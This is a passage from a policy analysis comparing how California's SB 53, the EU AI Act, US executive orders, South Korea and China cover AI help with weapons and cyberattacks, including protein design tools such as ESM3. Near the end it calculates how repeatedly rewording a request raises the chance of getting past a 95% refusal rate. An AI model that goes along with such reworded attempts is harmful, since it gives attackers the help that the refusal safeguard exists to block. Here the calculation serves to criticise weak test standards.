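The gap may be fairly small for testing. A model that can take over a network unattended can almost certainly help a person do so, so developers who test for the first ability will also learn a good deal about the model's ability to help. The gap matters more for a model that gives excellent advice but can't stay on track through a long attack. Its developer could find little risk under SB 53, even though a competent hacker using the model would keep the attack going.

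A developer may also choose to cover human-directed attacks in its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to test whether a model helps with such attacks might become enforceable. A company could argue that the statute defines a framework as its protocols for catastrophic risks, and that anything beyond those risks is voluntary.

The definition most clearly affects incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. If the hacker's attack falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer would not have to report the 60 deaths on that ground.

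The statute may also not require developers to report a foiled weapons plot. It requires "harm" for this kind of incident, and if the police arrest the plotter in time, there may be none. Yet the committee's examples of what a developer would report at once include discovering that a model helped develop a bioweapon. Most developers would presumably call the police even if the law didn't require it.

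Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review parts of SB 53 every year and advise the legislature on changes. It must consider the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the department does not have to consider whether the cyber condition should be wider.

### Who has to do what

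California's SB 53 covers a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model in the EU example, trained on 20 trillion tokens, used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so SB 53 would not cover it. A model of that size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

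The fuller duties apply only to large developers, those that with their affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

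A start-up with little revenue that trained an equally dangerous model would have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It would also have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the start-up ignored these duties. The legislators partly conceded Newsom's objection to SB 1047 by acknowledging in the act that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require another law.

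SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach and to follow it, but sets no minimum standard for that approach. A company could therefore comply by following a weak framework, and no provision forbids the release of a dangerous model. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, however, requires providers to reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised in their own documents.

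The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to be covered. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €500 million up to €15 million. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one. But a public finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt it more than the fine.

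The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Independent audits would have been a more systematic check. A committee amendment in July would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote.

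Illinois has adopted that idea in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers usually offer the same model in every state, so an audit for Illinois could also reveal failures that matter in California. But auditors check whether a company has done what the law requires, so they would have no reason to object if it ignored human-directed cyberattacks, unless the law or the company's own framework covered them.

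### Voluntary testing in Washington

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, again defines models by what they can do, but only in cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the order told agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, whose results would determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine each covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

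The order's scope is nearly the reverse of SB 53's. A test of cyber capability can cover help to a human hacker, which SB 53 leaves out, but the order does not make biological or chemical weapons a reason to examine a model. The order is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

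Earlier testing agreements had similar limits. They did not require anyone to publish the results, and they did not include every leading developer. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested one of OpenAI's cyber models.

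Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, whereas in California a large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework.

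The government has not always left the decision to companies. According to the same congressional briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order can work faster than any framework but gives other developers less guidance than a published definition would.

### Could federal law replace the state definitions?

Trump has also tried to discourage state regulation. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he complains that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. His example of a harmful state law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, a use-based law that does not deal with weapons or hacking. His compliance argument is weaker for SB 53, since few start-ups train models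 with 10²⁶ operations and those that do have lighter duties.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, but Congress can override state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting system, so a developer would not have to report the same event under two sets of rules.

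By July 2026, members of Congress had proposed several alternatives. One bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations before certain models are released, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act included security tests for frontier models. If Congress replaced the state laws with voluntary testing, no US law of this kind would require developers to plan for models helping with weapons. A federal law that copied SB 53 would apply its weapons rule nationwide, but its definition would exclude cyberattacks in which a hacker supervises the model.

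## Are biological design tools and specialised cyber models covered?

Most biological design tools probably fall outside both the EU's list of high-risk uses and its duties for general-purpose models, mainly because the European Commission looks for models that generate language. Cyber models usually meet that criterion because the Commission counts computer code as text. But a company that adapts another developer's model for hacking rarely takes on systemic-risk duties of its own.

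### What a biological design tool does

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, designs proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell.

In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe training ESM3 on the sequence, structure and function of proteins. They turned all three into tokens, hid some at random and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from the others. A scientist using ESM3 enters the features she wants, such as a few amino acids in fixed positions or a keyword for the protein's function, and the model predicts the rest.

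A chatbot gives an explanation that a novice can read, while the protein design model ESM3 usually returns a string of letters or a set of coordinates. Its user has to know what to ask for, and then make the protein to find out whether it works. EvolutionaryScale's paper *ESM3* describes how the company's scientists used the model to look for a new fluorescent protein. They made and tested 96 designs, and the one least like any natural protein glowed one-fiftieth as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins. They had the model continue from that design, tested another 96, and found one about as bright as the natural ones. Only 58% of its sequence matched the closest known fluorescent protein.

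California's SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere, but a developer could hardly use this exclusion for a molecule that did not exist before its tool designed it. This novelty also makes biological design tools hard to test for danger. A laboratory can safely make a glowing protein to see whether it works, but making a suspected toxin for the same reason would create the hazard that the test was supposed to assess.

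Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, notes that developers often release biological AI tools openly, and gives AlphaFold and the DNA model Evo 2 as examples. Many of these tools come from universities and research institutes, which may have no staff to monitor how people use them.

### How much danger do the tools add?

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this judgement on their own reading of the model's documentation and did not test it in a laboratory. They acknowledge that one of their steps combines obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection.

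Sceptics think those practical barriers matter most. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in 2025 and considered biological tools highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world danger by themselves. The fluorescent protein partly supports their view, because trained scientists had to make and test 192 designs to get it, and a novice with the same list of sequences would not have produced a working protein.

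How much danger a design tool adds depends on the user's skill at the other stages of an attack. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and a tool raises the chance of success at the design stage from 10% to 50%. For a trained team with a 50% chance at each of the other three stages, the overall chance of success would rise from 1.25% to 6.25%. For a novice with a 1% chance at each, it would rise from one in 10 million to one in two million. Both chances increase fivefold, but only the team's becomes large enough to worry about.

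The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for novices than for skilled groups. Hopkins similarly argues that chatbots may help more people to succeed, while biological models could make an attack or a laboratory accident far more destructive. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could supply the expertise a novice needs to use ESM3. The trial with 153 novices provides little support for that suggestion with mid-2025 models, which often gave participants wrong sequences.

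RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. An index like this can help a regulator decide which tools to examine first. It does not measure uplift, because a tool may be capable of something dangerous without making anyone more likely to achieve it.

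### ESM3 under the EU's definitions

ESM3 is not a high-risk system under Annex III, because none of the eight areas covers protein design. EvolutionaryScale offers the model for purposes such as medicine, research and clean energy, which are not on the list either. Only the chapter on general-purpose models could still cover ESM3, so Qureshi and colleagues compare it with the definition in Article 3(63).

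Developers can clearly integrate ESM3 into other products, as the definition requires. It is less clear whether the model has "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and label functions, but all three tasks concern proteins. The Act does not specify whether breadth within one field is enough.

The EU AI Act's recitals support different answers on whether a biological model such as ESM3 counts as general. Under Recital 98, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and ESM3 learns by self-supervision. It predicts hidden tokens, and the data itself supplies the right answers. Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples,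 which suggests that the legislators had chatbots and image generators in mind.

The European Commission tried to settle such cases in paragraph 17 of its 2025 guidelines. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Paragraph 19 explains that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission would normally exclude, for example, models of weather or physical systems, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave essentially the same criterion in July.

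Hopkins argues that ESM3 generates language, because amino acids combine into meaningful sequences as words combine into sentences. The Commission's text does not require the language to be human, and a footnote counts code as text. Qureshi and colleagues think that paragraph 19 still refers to human language. Their reading is more natural, because programmers read and write code to communicate instructions, whereas ESM3 cannot use amino acids to explain anything to its user. Qureshi and colleagues also say that ESM3 receives no human language at all, overlooking that it accepts and predicts keywords for a protein's function. But choosing from a fixed list of labels is much more limited than holding a conversation.

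Paragraph 17 is only an indicator, and paragraph 20 allows exceptions. A model that fails the paragraph 17 test still counts if it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Hopkins would apply this exception to ESM3, partly because other biological tools can work with its output. But almost any program's output can be another program's input, so the range of tasks that ESM3 performs by itself is better evidence.

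Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, it would be below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues see this as a sign that the legislators were thinking of biological dangers. That is probably right, but the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. That wording could refer to a chatbot that also processes DNA, so it does not settle whether a protein model counts as general-purpose.

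### A figure that belongs to a different model

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version of ESM3 because it would be the easiest for an attacker to copy and run. They say even the smallest version, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, comfortably passes the 10²³ threshold. But Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, which has about 70 times as many parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
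|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, shorter run | About 80 billion | 6.72 × 10²⁰ | No |
| 1.4 billion, longer run | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | No |
| 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | No |
| 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The open model has 1.4 billion parameters. A rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the model's longer run, that is 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 320 × 10⁹, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so either run used less than 3% of the compute threshold in paragraph 17.

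The correction weakens the argument that the language test keeps ESM3 outside the indicator, because that argument holds only for the largest version, which people can use only through EvolutionaryScale's online service. The open version also fails the compute test, so it would remain outside the indicator even if a court accepted that proteins are a language.

It also reveals a tension between the guidelines and Recital 98. The Commission says that developers use roughly 10²³ FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the same rule of thumb, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Biologists may train a useful protein model of that size on far fewer, as Hayes and colleagues did.

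The Commission first considered a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. It raised the figure partly because its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and other non-commercial groups, which it thought unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That reasoning makes sense for chatbots, because companies build the most capable ones, but less sense for biology, where a university may build one of the best tools and give it away.

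### Four proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret Article 3(63) broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. This would be the fastest remedy, and the only one that could impose safety duties without new legislation. But EvolutionaryScale could challenge the decision in court, and the Commission would have to show that a protein model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hopkins adds that designating models one at a time could produce inconsistent decisions and would miss any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention.

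Designation would also come too late for copies of the open model that people have downloaded since 2024. Qureshi and colleagues expect a provider to reduce the risk mainly by restricting access, which it cannot do for a file on someone else's computer. Designation would be more useful for a future version.

The second proposal is to revise the guidelines, which the Commission can do alone. If it only removed the language requirement, the largest ESM3 model, which EvolutionaryScale already controls, would meet the indicator, but the open version, which anyone can run, would not. Evo 2, which is open and above 10²³ FLOP, would also meet it.

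Qureshi and colleagues also suggest testing whether a model is general within its field. This test could cover the open ESM3 regardless of its training compute, though the Commission might then have to include models that do many different things with weather data. That would be tolerable if the developers of weather models only had to document training. But developers of biological models would have only the same duties unless the Commission also designated their models, because even the largest ESM3 used about a ninth of the training compute set by the 10²⁵ threshold. Qureshi and colleagues therefore prefer to combine new guidelines with designation.

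A more robust solution would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues would change Article 51, but legislators would also have to change the definitions, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to general-purpose models. That excludes a protein model outside that class, however dangerous it is. Qureshi and colleagues expect the legislative process to be long, though the ban on sexual deepfakes took only months.

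The remaining suggestion is to use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed EU Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues point out that export controls would not stop misuse inside the EU.

### The American threshold for biology

The United States briefly had a reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, because a specialised model might become dangerous with much less compute. The rule depended on a model's training data, so whether proteins count as a language would not have affected which models it covered.

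The order was in force when EvolutionaryScale released the largest ESM3 model, which was about 11 times above the biological threshold. The open version was at least 37 times below the threshold. Exceeding the threshold did not require a developer to add safeguards.

Nothing equivalent has replaced the order since Trump rescinded it. SB 53 would cover the largest ESM3 model only if it had been trained with more than 90 times as much compute, and Trump's 2026 order on testing does not cover biology. These rules therefore do not require a US developer to assess whether a protein model of this size could help with a weapon before releasing it.

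### Filtered data and controlled access

Hayes and colleagues took voluntary precautions before releasing the open model. They removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data by excluding proteins found only in viruses and proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed 14% of the function keywords so that users could not ask for proteins connected with viruses or toxins.

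They then compared the filtered model with one trained using the same compute but without the filtering. One test measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory results and 0 means none.

| Test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
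| Structure of viral proteins, accuracy score | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The filtering removed much of the model's ability to predict viral mutations but almost none of its ability with other proteins. It barely affected predictions of viral structure, perhaps because proteins from different organisms fold according to the same physical laws. The experiment measured predictions, so it does not show how much the filtering would hinder an attacker.

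The comparison between the two models does show a weakness of compute thresholds. Both used the same training compute, so no such threshold could distinguish them, even though one was considerably better with viruses. A rule for biological tools could instead require an assessment if the data a developer used included the most dangerous pathogens.

Such a rule would make some defensive research harder. EvolutionaryScale reports that two companies, BioNTech and InstaDeep, further trained an earlier open ESM model on proteins from the COVID-19 virus. Their version flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. That work needed both an open model and viral data. A government could let vetted laboratories use a version trained on the full data, but it would have to decide which laboratories to trust.

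EvolutionaryScale already controls access to its larger models, which Qureshi and colleagues say are available only through an online service with safety filtering. The company's scientists consider these models better at the hardest design tasks. Such a service lets the provider refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but someone has to pay for the computers and review applications for as long as it exists. A university can instead upload a model file once, and other scientists can then check its results and build on them for free.

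Epoch AI, a research organisation, found safeguards in only 3% of the 375 biological models it surveyed in 2025. Many of the others may be harmless and not need them. A law requiring safeguards would first have to identify the dangerous models, which neither the compute test nor the language test does well.

### Small models built for security work

Cyber models fit the EU's definitions more easily, because a program that finds or exploits a flaw counts as text under the Commission's definition. A security firm that trained an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch on one trillion tokens of code and technical writing would use about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold for a general-purpose model. Unless the model showed unusual generality, the firm would have no duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, and hacking is not a listed high-risk use.

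If the model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and it would meet the indicator. The firm could still argue under paragraph 20 that the model can do only a narrow set of security tasks. If the firm lost that argument, it would have only the basic duties on documentation and copyright, which would not require it to test whether the model could take over a hospital's network.

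If the model counted as general-purpose, the European Commission could also designate it as presenting systemic risk. The Commission says in its preliminary guidance on AI agents that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in that designation. These criteria suit cyber models, since a model that can carry out an intrusion by itself may be more dangerous than a larger one that only gives advice. But a provider does not have to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold.

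### Who answers for a modified model?

Most specialised models start as someone else's general model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify who is responsible after another company modifies a general model. The Commission treats the modifier as a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

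The general model from the EU example took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A security firm could use up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it without counting as a provider. Training it further on 10 billion tokens about software flaws would use 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.05% of the original training compute. The firm could repeat this more than 600 times before reaching the limit.

If the original compute is unknown, the firm may use a third of the relevant threshold instead, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. That is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk.

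The rule protects the many companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, such as a hotel that trains one on its own bookings. But it does not reliably identify dangerous modifications, because a small amount of well-chosen training can change what a model can do or what it refuses to do. It also lets firms use more compute to modify larger models without becoming their providers. A firm that used 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model would become the provider of the modified model if the original had taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but not if it had taken 10²⁵, although the second model would probably be better at hacking.

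The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that relied on this sentence would have a good defence against a fine, although the Commission could argue that compute is only an indicator and that the test is a significant change in systemic risk. On that argument, a firm would become a provider even if it used only light training to make a model dangerously good at breaking into computer systems.

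The FAQ also limits the duties of modifiers who become providers to documenting their changes and the new training data. For a model that presents systemic risk, this would omit the most important duties. The guidelines treat modifiers who become providers of such models separately, and Article 55 would require them to assess and reduce the risks.

| Model | Who has systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|
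| Small cyber model trained from scratch | Nobody, unless it is general-purpose and the Commission designates it |
| Small general model that a security firm adapts | Nobody, unless the Commission designates it |
| Model with systemic risk that a security firm adapts lightly | The original developer |
| Model with systemic risk that another firm retrains with over a third of the original compute | That firm for its version, and the original developer for the original |
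| Cyber version that the original developer makes | The original developer |

The last case includes the restricted models that frontier developers offer to security professionals. According to Orrick's comparison, further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and does not create a new model. If OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training a model with systemic risk, OpenAI cannot avoid Article 55 by arguing that the extra training used little compute.

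The original developer's duties give less protection when a security firm does the training. If the firm trains the model through the developer's online service, the developer can check what the firm is doing and stop it. But if the firm downloads the model, the developer has to anticipate before release how the model might be changed, and it cannot foresee every change.

The gap for small models probably matters less in cybersecurity than in biology, at least for now. The models with the best published results on simulated networks are large and general, and a small specialised model would have to match them before it became one of the main dangers. In biology, by contrast, a protein model that can't hold a conversation can already design molecules.

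The EU rules may cover some uses of biological tools indirectly. A general assistant can operate other software, and the Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to consider such use when they manage risks. If an assistant could run ESM3 for a user who didn't know how, its provider might have to test what the assistant could do with ESM3. Those duties wouldn't apply when a trained biologist ran ESM3 without an assistant, although she is the person most able to use its designs.

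## How do China, South Korea and the United Kingdom treat these dangers?

South Korea lists high-impact uses and also imposes a safety duty on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but very few models reach that threshold. China's binding rules mainly cover what public AI services generate, and its fullest discussion of weapons and cyberattacks is in non-binding guidance. The United Kingdom has no AI statute, so its AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

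The model from the EU example has 200 billion parameters, and training it on 20 trillion tokens took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the EU's systemic-risk duties to apply. Suppose its developer builds a general assistant on it and offers the assistant to the public in all three countries. One user who hopes to start an outbreak asks how a pathogen spreads, and another who wants to attack a hospital's server asks about a flaw in it.

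### South Korea's list of high-impact uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials considered the Act's safety obligations for frontier AI a world first. They were first only among countries, since the EU's systemic-risk duties had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since the start of January. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft decree applied the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, so the developer could not avoid it by staying in California.

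Like the EU, South Korea lists the uses it considers most consequential, and it calls the systems involved "high-impact AI". The list has ten named areas:

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- health care;
- medical devices;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric information in criminal investigations;
- decisions such as hiring and lending;
- transport;
- eligibility for public services;
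- the assessment of school pupils.

ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, gives the wording of the nuclear entry as the "safe management and operation of nuclear substances and facilities". A program that monitors a reactor's cooling system would be covered, because people could die if the program failed. An assistant that answered a would-be attacker's questions about nuclear material would not be managing or operating anything. The entry resembles the EU's entry on critical infrastructure, which also deals with components that fail.

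According to Bae, Kim & Lee, a Korean law firm, the Ministry of Science and ICT considers a system high-impact only if it is likely to significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and people use it in one of the listed areas. Because the second condition concerns actual use, a provider has less to gain from carefully wording its product description than it would in the EU. A system that helps with a biological weapon would easily meet the first condition, but however dangerous it is, it would not be high-impact unless people used it in a listed area.

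The Korean government could add weapons or hacking to the Act's list without asking the National Assembly for a new law, because the list has an open-ended last item. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, that item covers any other area that significantly affects life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". The European Commission, by contrast, cannot create a ninth area in Annex III.

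South Korea would still have to word the entry, and one that named pathogens as a subject would cover the nursing tutor just as a European entry would. The duties for high-impact AI would also be a poor fit, because they help a job applicant whom an assistant has rejected but do nothing to stop an attacker. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places these duties in Articles 33 to 35. They include explaining the system's results, protecting its users and having people oversee it.

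The list has had little effect so far, even on the uses it names. Jie reported that the government did not consider any domestic service high-impact when the law took effect. Lee (2025), in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, described a dispute over the draft decree between critics who called the result "effectively unregulated" and others who thought it would harm Korean competitiveness. Critics of the narrow scope were mostly concerned with human rights, so a longer list would probably have included more decisions about people.

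### South Korea's compute threshold

Article 32 of the Act is closer to the EU's duties for the most capable models. It applies to what the Act calls high-performance AI, regardless of its use. Cooley (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Baker Botts adds that the ministry's draft safety notice combined this figure with risk-based criteria.

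A developer whose system meets the test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. ECIPE notes that the developer submits the results to the science minister, who decides how companies should carry out the work.

The example model used 24% of the compute in the Korean threshold, so its developer has no duty under Article 32. Training the same model on 90 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeded the compute threshold. According to Jie, the threshold covers very few models. The government does not appear to have named a model that must comply.

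Article 32 doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. It refers to risks in general, without limiting them to the system's intended purpose, so it is most naturally read to include the risk of misuse. But a company could spend most of its effort on bias or service failures and still claim to have assessed its risks. The EU's Code of Practice prevents this by naming four risks that signatories must always assess. The Korean minister sets the method and could do something similar.

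*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, criticises the compute trigger as a poor predictor of risk. The two versions of ESM3 support this, since they used the same compute but differed considerably in their ability with viral proteins. But if compute predicts danger badly, a threshold will also miss some dangerous models, possibly including the example model, so the criticism does not show that South Korea should regulate fewer models.

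South Korea's penalties are light. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes fines of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's fuller duties, takes in that much in about 21 minutes. The fines apply to three breaches: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, and disobeying the minister's order to stop or correct something. A company that skipped its risk assessment would therefore face a fine only after ignoring an order to carry it out.

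An order to stop offering a product would cost such a company far more than the fine, so the minister has some power over developers. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so the first ones would come in late January 2027 at the earliest.

For now, the developer of the example assistant has only transparency duties in South Korea. It must tell people that they are using generative AI and label what the assistant produces. Shin & Kim, another Korean law firm, notes that the Act does not regulate users, so neither attacker has any duty under it. Some Korean protection is voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists the Korean company Naver among twelve developers that have published a policy on severe risks.

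### China's rules on content and registration

China's rules apply before a public assistant is launched. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment, and providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, these services include general chatbots.

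The measures forbid certain content, such as text that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or spreads ethnic hatred. An accurate explanation of how a pathogen spreads or a description of a server flaw does none of these. A regulator could argue that such an answer endangers national security, which the measures also forbid. But that argument would apply equally to the doctoral student's question and the maintainer's.

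Article 14 is more useful against the two attackers. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must act, for example by warning the user, limiting the service or closing the account. It must also keep records and report the user to the authorities. This duty covers weapons and hacking without naming them, because both are crimes. Anthropic does something similar voluntarily when it bans accounts and informs the authorities.

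The duty covers only what a provider "discovers", so a provider that hardly looks will have little to report. The article also applies only after someone has begun to misuse the assistant, and does not require the developer to find out beforehand whether the assistant could help. In China, the illegal activity that a provider must report can include political speech, so a system that is good at finding would-be poisoners can also be used to find dissidents.

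### What the Chinese test questions measure

Before launch, providers test their services against security requirements that a standards committee known as TC260 published in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, which include violations of "socialist core values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It sets three numerical tests:

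| Test questions | Minimum number in the provider's collection | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The document briefly advises providers to watch for people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But neither danger is among the 31 risks, so a provider can pass all three tests without asking its assistant any questions about them.

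The pass marks would also be too low for weapons. If an assistant refused each request with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, someone who asked in *n* different ways would get at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 14 attempts, the chance is about 51%. The attacker might need more attempts in practice, because refusals are not independent and an assistant that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one. Still, a pass rate makes more sense for offensive content, where each bad answer does a little harm, than for a danger where one detailed answer might be enough.

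Western legislators could borrow China's limit on refusing harmless questions. Neither Article 55 of the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets one. The Chinese limit currently does little for honest virologists, because the harmless questions mostly concern subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. A regulator could add questions from working biologists and security testers.

China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical standards and strengthening the monitoring of risks, but does not require developers to test their models. An older provision forbids anyone to supply tools made specifically for intrusions, or to give technical support to people they know are attacking networks. A general assistant is not made specifically for intrusions, and its provider usually doesn't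 know what the user is planning.

### Weapons in the Chinese safety framework

TC260 has dealt with weapons and cyberattacks much more directly in its guidance. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which reproduces the committee's English text, covers the danger that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain weapons, as well as cyberattacks that automatically find and exploit flaws in many targets. The wording is close to that of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which suggests that the Chinese drafters had read it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

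The second version followed on 15 September 2025. It classifies risks in more detail than the first and introduces principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Sheehan and Singer write that the framework sets out how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks. They consider it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

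The new version warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It highlights retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Extremists and terrorists might use this technique to acquire such knowledge. One proposed countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training.

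This countermeasure doesn't match the warning very well. If an assistant can look up a document, leaving that document out of the training data will not stop the assistant from using it. Filtering could still help, because a model that has learned less about a subject may be worse at combining what it finds and correcting the user's mistakes. EvolutionaryScale's experiment with ESM3 showed that removing viral data can weaken a specialised model considerably. For a general assistant, developers would also need to control which documents it can retrieve, and the provider cannot do that if a customer connects the model to its own document collection.

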